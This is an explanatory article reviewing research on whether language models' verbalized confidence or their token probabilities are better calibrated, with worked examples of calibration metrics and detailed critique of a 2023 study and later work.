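# Whether stated confidence is better calibrated than token probability in RLHF-tuned language models

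## What are stated confidence and token probability, and how is calibration measured?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write with much the same fluency whether an answer is right or wrong. There are two main ways to judge how far to trust a particular answer. One is to ask the model for its stated confidence, which many researchers call verbalized confidence and which the model writes next to its answer as, for example, "90%" or "fairly likely". The other is to compute a token score from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens (words or pieces of words) of its answer.

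Stated confidence and token probability often differ, and researchers disagree about which to trust. Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that chat models' stated confidence was usually closer than token probability to their actual rate of correct answers. Later studies have reached conflicting results, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which score looks better can depend on the method of comparison, even when the answers stay the same. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that users and most downstream software see only the text a model writes, so they act on its stated confidence. Token probabilities are useful to people who can access them, mainly for analysis, training and deciding when a system should decline to answer.

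### One question, four numbers

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model then either picks the most probable token or samples one, which means drawing it at random in proportion to the probabilities.

An example is the trivia question "Who painted *The Night Watch*?", whose correct answer is Rembrandt. The figures below are invented, and each word counts as one token for simplicity.

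To get a **stated confidence**, researchers prompt the model for an answer and the probability that the answer is correct. The model might write "Rembrandt van Rijn, 95%". It generates the 95% as text, so that number need not match the probability the model gave to the word "Rembrandt".

The **length-normalized likelihood** starts from the words of the answer. Suppose the model gave "Rembrandt" a probability of 0.70, then "van" 0.40, then "Rijn" practically 1. The probability of the whole sequence is the product, 0.28. Every extra token multiplies in another factor of at most one, so long answers tend to score low simply for being long. The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean over the $n$ tokens of the answer $y$ to the question $x$:

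$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)^{1/n} = (0.70 \times 0.40 \times 1.00)^{1/3} \approx 0.65$$

The 0.40 in that product reflects the 60% chance that the model would have stopped after "Rembrandt", not any doubt about art history. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) explains that token probabilities measure uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim, so a claim with many paraphrases can have a low probability in each of them. Taking the geometric mean does not fix this. Token probabilities can also be too high when a model reasons before answering. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical questions, notes that the tokens of a final answer can be highly probable given the model's own faulty reasoning. The likelihood of a text is different from the probability that its answer is correct,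 and using the first to estimate the second requires choosing which tokens to count and how to combine them.

**Sampled frequency** gets round the paraphrases by counting meanings. The experimenter puts the question to the model many times, groups the answers that mean the same, and takes the share that agree. Ten samples might give "Rembrandt" four times, "Rembrandt van Rijn" three times, "Vermeer" twice and "Frans Hals" once, so that the painter Rembrandt has a sampled frequency of 0.7. In effect this estimates a sum over all the wordings $z$ that express the answer $k$:

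$$p(k \mid x) = \sum_{z \text{ means } k} p(z \mid x)$$

Here the short form has a probability of 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 and the long form 0.28, which add up to 0.70. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) make the same point with "Paris" and "It's Paris" in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They drew 50 samples per question and, for most free-text answers, needed a second language model to group the results. Sampled frequency doesn't require access to probabilities, but it depends on the grouping rule and the number of samples.

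To get the **option-letter probability**, the experimenter rewrites the question as multiple choice: (A) Vermeer, (B) Rembrandt, (C) Frans Hals, (D) Jan Steen. The model answers with a letter, and the score is the probability it assigns to that letter, say 0.88 for B. Each option corresponds to a single token, so the paraphrase problem goes away. But the task also changes, because the model only has to pick Rembrandt from four names rather than come up with the name itself.

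So one model has produced 0.95, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.88 for one question. Three of these numbers could reasonably be called "token probability", and a study that compares stated confidence with "the model's probabilities" has chosen one of the three.

Another score, P(True), is the probability a model assigns to "True" when shown a proposed answer and asked whether it is true or false. Like stated confidence, it is a judgement about the answer, but the number comes from token probabilities.

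### Measuring calibration

A set of confidences is calibrated if the answers given 80% confidence turn out right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition for image and document classifiers, and work on language models has taken it over:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

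Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. Asking whether 95% was the right confidence for the Rembrandt answer is meaningful only if there are other answers at 95% to compare it with.

The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

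$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.75. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 24 are right, which is exactly 0.60. The first bin has a gap of 0.15 and the second has none:

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.09$$

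An ECE of 0.09 means that confidence and accuracy differ by nine percentage points on average. ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so researchers also draw a reliability diagram, which plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, as in the first bin here.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that estimates of ECE are statistically biased and sensitive to the choice of bins, which researchers rarely justify. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, while other researchers put an equal number of answers in each, so small differences between ECE values from separate papers mean little. A model can also have a low ECE even if its confidence scores don't help users decide which answers to doubt. The model in the example was right 69 times out of 100, so its ECE would have been zero if it had attached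 a confidence of 0.69 to every answer.

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

In the example, the score is 0.222. Lower is better, and the expected score is lowest when the stated probabilities match the true ones. But the score depends both on whether the probabilities are right on average and on whether they separate good answers from bad. Assigning a flat confidence of 0.69 to every answer scores 0.214, slightly better than the original confidences, because overconfidence in the 0.9 group raises the original score more than the weak sorting lowers it.

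Separation alone is what AUROC measures (the name stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\hat{p}_{\text{right}} > \hat{p}_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\hat{p}_{\text{right}} = \hat{p}_{\text{wrong}})$$

The example gives an AUROC of 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance, and a constant confidence of 0.69 gives exactly 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so a model that wrote 0.99 instead of 0.9 and 0.98 instead of 0.6 would still score 0.58 while becoming badly overconfident.

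Miscalibration of the kind in the example is often easy to repair after the fact. The simplest method is temperature scaling. A model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, $z_k$ for option $k$, and temperature scaling divides all of them by one number $T$ first:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and a $T$ below 1 moves them further apart. The engineer chooses the $T$ that best fits a set of labelled examples kept separate from the test data. Accuracy does not change, because the most probable option stays the same. Guo and colleagues found this one-parameter fix surprisingly effective. For one image classifier with 100 categories, it cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

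When only a single confidence $p$ is available, without logits, the same operation divides the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by $T$. With $T = 2$, the confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 in the worked example become 0.75 and 0.55, and the ECE drops from 0.09 to 0.02. The AUROC stays at 0.58 because the order of the answers does not change. Comparing raw ECE can therefore heavily penalize a score for miscalibration that fitting $T$ would correct, but no such rescaling can fix poor separation between correct and incorrect answers.

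### Base models and chat models

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and its loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow requests. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests with good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training moves the chat model towards replies that the reward model scores highly. RLHF therefore optimizes a score, whereas pretraining and ordinary instruction tuning teach the model to imitate text. Researchers suspected early on that calibration got worse during RLHF.

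### What researchers believed by early 2023

The case for trusting token probabilities came mostly from base models. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the largest models' probabilities for the option letters were well calibrated. This was true on BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and even on TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt models towards popular falsehoods. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

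The result held only when the model saw the lettered options before it chose. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell, and even the 52-billion-parameter model was biased against picking that option. Good calibration among concrete options is thus a weaker ability than knowing whether a given answer is true. Kadavath and colleagues tested the harder ability by applying P(True) to answers the model itself had written. Without examples in the prompt, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and clustered near 50%. With 20 examples, they became reasonably calibrated, and answers rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than the average answer.

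They also briefly tried stated confidence, training a model to answer a question about its own confidence with figures such as 10% or 20%. They hoped this would generalize well to new kinds of question. Early experiments showed no major gains, so they used a separate numerical output instead, but they said the idea deserved another look.

Later work has strengthened the finding for base models and extended it to free-text answers. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using sampled frequency to measure confidence on trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without first writing out their reasoning, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many of the instruction-tuned versions were miscalibrated, typically overconfident.

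In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues ran what they described as a quick experiment on a model after RLHF and found that its option-letter probabilities appeared very miscalibrated. Dividing the logits by a single temperature, 2.5, largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. At least in that model, RLHF had made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them. The researchers added that more intensive training might do damage that rescaling could not undo.

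The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plotted calibration on a subset of MMLU before and after post-training that included RLHF. The ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.074. These values cover the probabilities of all four answer letters on every question, so they are not directly comparable with an ECE computed only on chosen answers. They also concern only one model and one format. OpenAI did not show results after temperature scaling, so it is unclear whether this would have corrected GPT-4's calibration as it had for Anthropic's model. Few developers have published similar figures since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

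The calibration of token probability also varied a good deal between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), from the same month, measured it on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while answers to which its predecessor, GPT-3.5, gave a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. On those questions at least, it would have been harder for stated confidence to outperform token probability in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5.

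The main evidence on stated confidence was an experiment by Lin and colleagues, who trained GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, to state a confidence with its answers to arithmetic problems. The training set had about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. The target confidence for each problem was GPT-3's own accuracy on problems of that type, so if it got 30% of some class of subtractions right, it learned to write 30% beside its answers to them. They then tested the model on two unfamiliar kinds of problem, "multiply-divide" questions with one correct answer each and "multi-answer" questions with several, such as "Name any prime number below 208".

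The table gives the results in percent, and lower values are better. The calibration error is an expected calibration error (ECE) computed with the same number of predictions in each bin. The constant is the single confidence that worked best on the training problems.

| Confidence score | Multi-answer: Brier score | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier score | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
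|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after fine-tuning | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Length-normalized likelihood, no training | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Same constant for every answer | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

Stated confidence did clearly better on questions with many correct answers. This is as expected, because when dozens of primes are valid answers, the model spreads its probability over them and each one gets a low probability. On questions with a single correct answer, the untrained token score was better on both measures, and the stated numbers had more than twice the calibration error of the constant baseline. The experiment showed that a model could learn to put a useful confidence into words, but not that stated confidence is generally better than token probability. The pattern in the table suggests that the result depends a good deal on the type of question.

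Lin and colleagues also found that GPT-3's stated confidence was almost as well calibrated without fine-tuning when the prompt included 50 solved examples. But those examples included accurate confidences, so the model was still being shown how to state its confidence, and the questions were still arithmetic. By early 2023, millions of people were using chat models that would give a percentage confidence on any topic without examples. RLHF appeared to have harmed the calibration of these models' token probabilities, and it was not known whether their stated percentages were any better calibrated.

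## What did the 2023 study test and find?

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested five chat models. They asked each model short factual questions, obtained a confidence for every answer by several methods, and measured how far each kind of confidence was from the model's accuracy. Stated confidence was usually closer than the token score, and the models needed no extra training to produce it. According to the abstract, it often cut the expected calibration error (ECE) "by a relative 50%". Reductions of that size were common when the model had to list four possible answers. With the simplest prompt, which asks for one answer and one probability, stated confidence still did better in most comparisons, but usually by a much smaller margin.

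### Models, questions and grading

The five models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, and Meta's Llama-2-70B-Chat. Meta had published its model's weights (the learned numbers that define it), so anyone could run it and read its probabilities directly. The other four were available only through their developers' interfaces.

Tian and colleagues took questions from three public datasets. They drew 1,000 from TriviaQA, written by trivia enthusiasts, and 1,000 from SciQ, a crowdsourced set of science exam questions, and used all 817 from TruthfulQA. The models did not see the web pages that accompany the TriviaQA questions. They answered in free text instead of choosing from a list, so the study has no results on option-letter probability, the measure used in much of the earlier evidence that token probabilities are well calibrated.

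Free-text answers are harder to grade than multiple-choice letters. If the answer key has "Rembrandt" and the model writes "Rembrandt van Rijn", an exact-match program will mark it wrong. Tian and colleagues instead asked GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 whether the model's answer was essentially equivalent to the one in the key. They describe this step as a challenge, especially where a dataset lists only one acceptable wording. Grading too strictly lowers the measured accuracy and makes every confidence score look too high. The risk is probably greatest on TruthfulQA, whose reference answers are often whole sentences, so some of the very large calibration errors on that dataset may come from the grading.

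### A token score from ten samples

Token probabilities were not available for many chat models, so Tian and colleagues used repeated sampling to estimate the score that did worse in most of the comparisons. OpenAI, for example, added token probabilities to its chat interface only on 15 December 2023, several weeks after the paper's final revision. The paper calls the sampled score the model's "conditional probability", and in some captions its "log probabilities", although both terms suggest that it was read directly from token probabilities.

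Stated confidence beat sampled frequency. To measure sampled frequency, the researchers drew ten answers to each question and used a language model to group them by meaning. They took the most common answer as the model's answer and its share of the ten as the confidence. They did not test length-normalized likelihood, so their results do not show whether stated confidence would have beaten a score computed from the token probabilities of a single answer.

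Ten samples give a coarse estimate because the score can take only ten values, from 0.1 to 1.0. An answer with a true probability of 0.85 appears in all ten samples about one time in five, and is then given a confidence of 100%. Choosing the most common answer also biases the score upwards. If a model is evenly split between Rembrandt and Vermeer, the more frequent answer will make up 62% of ten samples on average, although each has a probability of 50%. Tian and colleagues tried 20 samples with GPT-3.5 and found no meaningful improvement in calibration, so the small number of samples probably explains little of that model's error.

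The sampling settings may have mattered more for Claude. The researchers kept each closed model's defaults, which for the Claude models included a top-p of 0.7. At each step, top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches the top-p value, and discards the rest. With a top-p of 0.7, a single-token answer with a probability of 75% would appear in all ten samples and get a confidence of 100%. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 ran with a top-p of 1.0, which discards nothing. Claude's sampled frequencies therefore estimated a sharpened version of the model's probabilities, and they might have been better calibrated without the cut-off.

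The two kinds of confidence also came from different prompts and sometimes applied to different answers. The stated probability was for the answer the model gave when asked for both an answer and a probability, while the sampled frequency was for the answer it gave most often when asked only for an answer.

For GPT-3.5, the researchers also tested P(True), in which the model judges whether a proposed answer is true. They again had to estimate the probability of "True" by sampling. P(True) did worse than sampled frequency on all three datasets.

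### Ways of asking for a confidence

In the simplest prompt, which Tian and colleagues call one-stage, the model gives its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct in a single reply. They also wrote versions that ask for two or four guesses, each with a probability, and kept only the guess with the highest probability. Asked who painted *The Night Watch*, a model might write "Rembrandt 0.80, Hals 0.10, Vermeer 0.06, Steen 0.04". The recorded answer would be Rembrandt, with a confidence of 0.80. The idea of asking for several guesses came from psychology research, which had found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives before answering.

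In a two-stage prompt, the model first gives one, two or four answers with no mention of confidence, and the researcher then asks in a second turn how likely each answer is to be correct. In one variant, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers (chain of thought), and this reasoning stays in the conversation when the model rates the answer.

In the remaining prompts, the model expresses its confidence in words instead of numbers. It picks from a fixed list of phrases that runs from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", and the researchers convert each phrase into a probability. One conversion used an online survey by Fagen-Ulmschneider (2019), *Perception of Probability Words*, in which 123 people, mostly undergraduates, gave the percentage they associated with each phrase. The median was 95% for "almost certain", 70% for "likely" and 20% for "unlikely". People agreed less on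 "highly likely", where the middle half of the answers ran from 80% to 95%, than on "about even", which at least half of them put at exactly 50%.

The other conversion based each phrase's value on how often the model was right when it used the phrase, rather than on what people mean by it. Tian and colleagues measured this accuracy on a set of questions with known answers that they had set aside. If 50% of a model's "likely" answers to those questions were right, "likely" counted as 0.5 in the test. Phrases the model didn't use on those questions kept their survey values.

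### The measures

The researchers reported ECE before and after temperature scaling, the Brier score after scaling, and a measure they call AUC. This is the area under a curve showing the accuracy of the remaining answers as the model skips more of its least confident ones, and it differs from the AUROC that many later papers use. A model that is right more often tends to score higher on this AUC, even if its confidence is no better at picking out mistakes.

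Tian and colleagues describe ECE as an average "(squared)" error between confidence and accuracy, but their figures make sense as averages of the absolute gap, which is the usual formula. The figures cannot be averages of squared gaps, because such an average can never exceed the Brier score of the same confidences. For Claude 1's likelihood phrases on TruthfulQA, they report a scaled ECE of 0.358 and a scaled Brier score of 0.340.

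Unscaled ECE best matches an ordinary user's situation, because someone who reads "90%" in a chat window takes it as 90% and has no labelled examples to correct it with. Stated confidence leads by more after temperature scaling, but the ranking changes in some cases under the Brier score and AUC.

### Llama-2 before and after tuning

Tian and colleagues suspected that RLHF had damaged token probabilities, so they tested this on a model whose base version was public. They compared the token probabilities of the base model, Llama-2-70B, with those of Llama-2-70B-Chat, which Meta had tuned for conversation. The chat model was generally worse calibrated, by both ECE and AUC. They present this as a replication of OpenAI's finding for GPT-4, and it extends that finding to another developer's model and to free-text answers.

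The comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF, because Meta first trained the chat model on examples of good replies and then applied RLHF. Either stage, or both, could have worsened calibration. The researchers attribute the loss of calibration to RLHF, which they say rewards a model for concentrating probability on the most preferred answer, whereas pretraining rewards it for matching how often each possible answer occurs. They did not test this explanation. They also claim only that stated confidence reverses some of the loss.

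### Results with one, two and four guesses

The table gives the unscaled ECE (lower is better) for sampled frequency and the three one-stage numerical prompts. The last row is the average over the 15 pairs of model and dataset, weighted equally.

| Model | Dataset | Sampled frequency | Stated, one guess | Stated, two guesses | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.054 |
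| GPT-3.5 | SciQ | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.132 | 0.065 |
| GPT-3.5 | TruthfulQA | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.361 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4 | SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.315 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | TriviaQA | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.075 |
| Claude 1 | SciQ | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.207 | 0.151 |
| Claude 1 | TruthfulQA | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.450 | 0.372 |
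| Claude 2 | TriviaQA | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| Claude 2 | SciQ | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.134 | 0.048 |
| Claude 2 | TruthfulQA | 0.409 | 0.345 | 0.359 | 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | TriviaQA | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.060 | 0.069 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | SciQ | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.153 | 0.105 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | TruthfulQA | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.340 | 0.231 |
| Average | | 0.254 | 0.220 | 0.188 | 0.134 |

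With one guess, stated confidence has a lower error than token probability in 12 of the 15 pairs, but it halves the error in only three, the TriviaQA results for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2. The average error falls by 14%. With two guesses, stated confidence has the lower error in 14 pairs, again halves it in three, and lowers the average by 26%. With four guesses, it also has the lower error in 14 pairs, but halves it in eight and lowers the average by 47%.

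The 50% reduction in the abstract therefore describes the four-guess prompt fairly, but is a poor description of what most people would try first. The one-guess prompt also halves the error in seven pairs after temperature scaling of both scores. In the paper's introduction, Tian and colleagues link reductions of over 50% to multiple guesses combined with temperature scaling, but the abstract omits these conditions.

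The gain from the one-guess prompt also depends heavily on the dataset. Averaged over the five models, the prompt nearly halves the error on TriviaQA, from 0.106 to 0.057. On SciQ's science questions, the error barely moves, from 0.228 to 0.220, so asking for a single answer and a percentage is about as good as counting ten samples, though it takes much less compute. On TruthfulQA, whose questions are built around popular misconceptions, the error falls from 0.428 to 0.382. Neither score is very trustworthy there, since a model that claimed 90% confidence in every answer and got 52% right would also have an error of about 0.38.

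With the one-guess prompt, stated confidence had a higher calibration error than sampled frequency in three cases, all involving Claude. These were Claude 1 on SciQ (0.265 against 0.216) and, by a small margin, TruthfulQA (0.440 against 0.432), and Claude 2 on SciQ (0.204 against 0.181). Claude 1 had the highest stated-confidence error of the five models, and Tian and colleagues conclude that it was much weaker than the others at putting its confidence into words. Claude 2's stated confidence was about as well calibrated on SciQ as GPT-4's (0.204 and 0.201), but its sampled frequency had the lowest error of any model on that dataset. The comparison therefore depends on how well calibrated the token score is, as well as the stated confidence.

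The four-guess prompt loses only with Claude 1 on TriviaQA, by 0.075 to 0.074, which is effectively a tie. The tables have no error bars, but an accuracy measured on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The margin for a difference between the two scores is probably somewhat smaller, because both come from the same questions. Seven of the 12 one-guess wins are larger than 0.03, and so is one of the three losses, Claude 1 on SciQ. The other seven differences are too small to be strong evidence individually.

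Extra guesses helped where the models were badly calibrated with one. On SciQ and TruthfulQA, every model had a lower error with four guesses than with one. On TriviaQA, where one guess already worked well, four guesses raised the error for GPT-4 from 0.024 to 0.041 and for Claude 1 from 0.049 to 0.075. Tian and colleagues compare the overall improvement to the way people benefit from considering alternatives.

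Another possible explanation is that a model gives its top answer a lower probability when it has to assign probabilities to four candidates. Lower probabilities reduce the ECE of an overconfident model even if they are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and they can increase the ECE of a nearly calibrated model. The results on the three datasets fit this pattern. ECE alone cannot show how much of the gain comes from better estimates for particular answers and how much from generally lower probabilities.

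### Sensitivity to the prompt

The researchers tested the widest range of prompts on GPT-3.5. Its unscaled ECE shows how much the verdict depends on the way of asking.

| Method, GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled frequency | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True) | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| One guess, confidence in the same reply | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| One guess, confidence in a second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
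| Reasoning and one guess, confidence in a second turn | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| Two guesses, confidence in the same reply | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.361 |
| Two guesses, confidence in a second turn | 0.047 | 0.169 | 0.395 |
| Four guesses, confidence in the same reply | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Four guesses, confidence in a second turn | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.270 |
| Likelihood phrase, survey values | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
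| Likelihood phrase, fitted values | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

Asking for the confidence in a second turn removed most of the advantage of the one-guess prompt. On TriviaQA, the error nearly doubled, from 0.068 to 0.131, close to that of sampled frequency. On SciQ, it rose to 0.340, well above the 0.256 of sampled frequency. A researcher who used only this prompt on SciQ would have reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-3.5.

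When GPT-3.5 gave two guesses, asking for its confidence in a second turn did little harm. The error was 0.169 on SciQ, against 0.132 for the same prompt in one turn, and on TriviaQA it was slightly lower than in one turn. This is some evidence against the idea that the model defends an answer once it has committed to it, although P(True), which also has the model rate an answer it has already been shown, did badly too. Having a rival answer to compare seems to have mattered more than when the model stated its confidence. Tian and colleagues do not explain the difference. They note that one-stage and two-stage results sometimes differ drastically, and leave open how to make a model's calibration less sensitive to the prompt.

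The study also concludes that chain of thought does not improve the calibration of stated confidence. This conclusion needs some care because the chain-of-thought prompt asks for the confidence in a second turn. With GPT-3.5, that prompt had a slightly lower error on all three datasets than the other two-stage prompt with one guess, but a higher error on all three than the one-stage prompt. Reasoning therefore did not make up for the error added by the second turn, but its effect in a one-stage prompt remains unknown. Reasoning also helps less when a question asks for a fact that the model either remembers or does not.

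Likelihood phrases worked about as well as numbers. Across all five models, the phrases with survey values beat sampled frequency in 11 of the 15 pairs, with an average error of 0.204. They had lower error than the one-guess numerical prompt in eight pairs and higher error in seven. Tian and colleagues were surprised that numbers did so well, given earlier evidence that language models represent them poorly.

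Among the methods tested on every model, the phrases with fitted values had the lowest average error, 0.071. They beat sampled frequency in 14 of the 15 pairs, tied in the other, and halved the error in 11. The comparison favors the phrases, because their values were fitted using questions with known answers, while the sampled frequencies were left unscaled. Assigning each phrase the accuracy the model achieved with it almost guarantees a low ECE on similar questions, even if the model uses the same phrase for every answer.

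### Changes between versions

Tian and colleagues posted a first version of the paper in May 2023 and a revised one in October, and presented the work that December in Singapore at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. The revision added Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat, which Anthropic and Meta had released in July, so the comparison of Llama-2 before and after tuning is also new in the October version. The GPT-3.5 figures come from a model the researchers accessed in June, after posting the first version.

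The researchers also revised the abstract. In May, they attributed a reduction of over 50% in calibration error to a combination of prompting strategy and temperature scaling. In October, they wrote that stated confidence was "typically better-calibrated" and often reduced the error by half. The new wording is more cautious about how often the gain occurs, but it omits the prompting strategy and temperature scaling that produce it.

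The October abstract lists ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude as the models for which the finding holds, but not Llama-2. In the discussion, Tian and colleagues call the Llama-2 results mixed. Llama-2's stated confidence had a lower unscaled ECE than its sampled frequency on all three datasets with one, two or four guesses, but sampled frequency often did better on the other measures.

### Stated limits

The researchers limit their conclusions to factual recall. They leave open whether the results would hold for reasoning or arithmetic, and whether good calibration on short answers could make longer texts more reliable, perhaps by breaking a long text into short questions. They also found that models differed greatly in their ability to state a confidence, but could not say why, partly because the developers of the closed models had published few training details.

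That lack of detail limits what the study can establish about RLHF. All five models had been through some form of preference tuning, and the researchers report stated confidence only for these tuned versions. Several of them could state fairly well-calibrated confidences, but the results don't show that RLHF gave them this ability, or that a model tuned only on examples of good replies would lack it.

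Researchers can no longer repeat most of the experiment through the developers' standard interfaces. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude 1 as retired on 6 November 2024 and Claude 2 as retired on 21 July 2025, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Llama-2-70B-Chat is the only one of the five models that anyone can still download and test with its actual token probabilities, but the study's researchers considered its results the least consistent.

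## Does the result hold on free-text questions with other models?

Three later studies tested other chat models on short factual questions and read the token probabilities directly. In all three, token probability was usually better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. This test differs from the 2023 one by Tian and colleagues, who mainly measured how far a stated percentage was from the model's accuracy and estimated token probability by counting repeated answers. Two further studies, on reasoning tasks and multiple-choice questions, also mostly favor token probability.

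### "Certain" or "uncertain"

In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with short answers. The prompt asked for an answer of a few words, followed by "certain" if the model was sure and "uncertain" if not. For the token score, the researchers averaged the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, which ranks answers in the same order as length-normalized likelihood. They counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer.

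To compare a two-way label with a continuous score, they converted the score into a two-way label too. They found the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones on 20% of the questions and applied it to the other 80%. Their main measure, alignment, is the share of answers that are either labeled certain and right or labeled uncertain and wrong.

The token score had the higher alignment for all four models, for example 0.725 against 0.451 for Llama-2. But Llama-2 got only 29.6% of the questions right, so ignoring its confidence and marking every answer "uncertain" would have given an alignment of 0.704.

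The table compares both scores with the better of the two constant labels. It includes two more sets of 1,513 questions each, on which Ni and colleagues tested only the OpenAI models because the other two often refused questions containing names. Parent questions ask for the name of a celebrity's mother or father. Child questions give the parent's name and ask for the name of a child, which is harder because such facts are rarer in training text.

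| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Best constant label | Stated label | Token score, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Natural Questions | 0.296 | 0.704 | 0.451 | 0.725 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Natural Questions | 0.298 | 0.702 | 0.626 | 0.719 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Natural Questions | 0.402 | 0.598 | 0.518 | 0.655 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Natural Questions | 0.423 | 0.577 | 0.525 | 0.674 |
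| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Parent | 0.548 | 0.548 | 0.642 | 0.685 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Parent | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.620 | 0.767 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Child | 0.154 | 0.846 | 0.724 | 0.859 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Child | 0.132 | 0.868 | 0.680 | 0.882 |

The best constant label is "uncertain" on Natural Questions and Child, and "certain" on Parent, where the models were right more than half the time. On Natural Questions, all four models' stated labels did worse than the constant label. The tuned token score did better than the constant for all four models, but by only about two points for Llama-2 and Mistral, compared with six and ten points for the OpenAI models. On Child, the token score beat the constant by little more than one point, or about 17 of 1,200 answers.

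The stated labels scored lower than the constant because the models used "certain" too often. Llama-2 labelled 81% of its answers "certain", and only 34% of those were right. Even for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most accurate of the four, only 47% of the "certain" answers were right. When fewer than half of the "certain" answers are right, relabelling all of them as "uncertain" raises the alignment.

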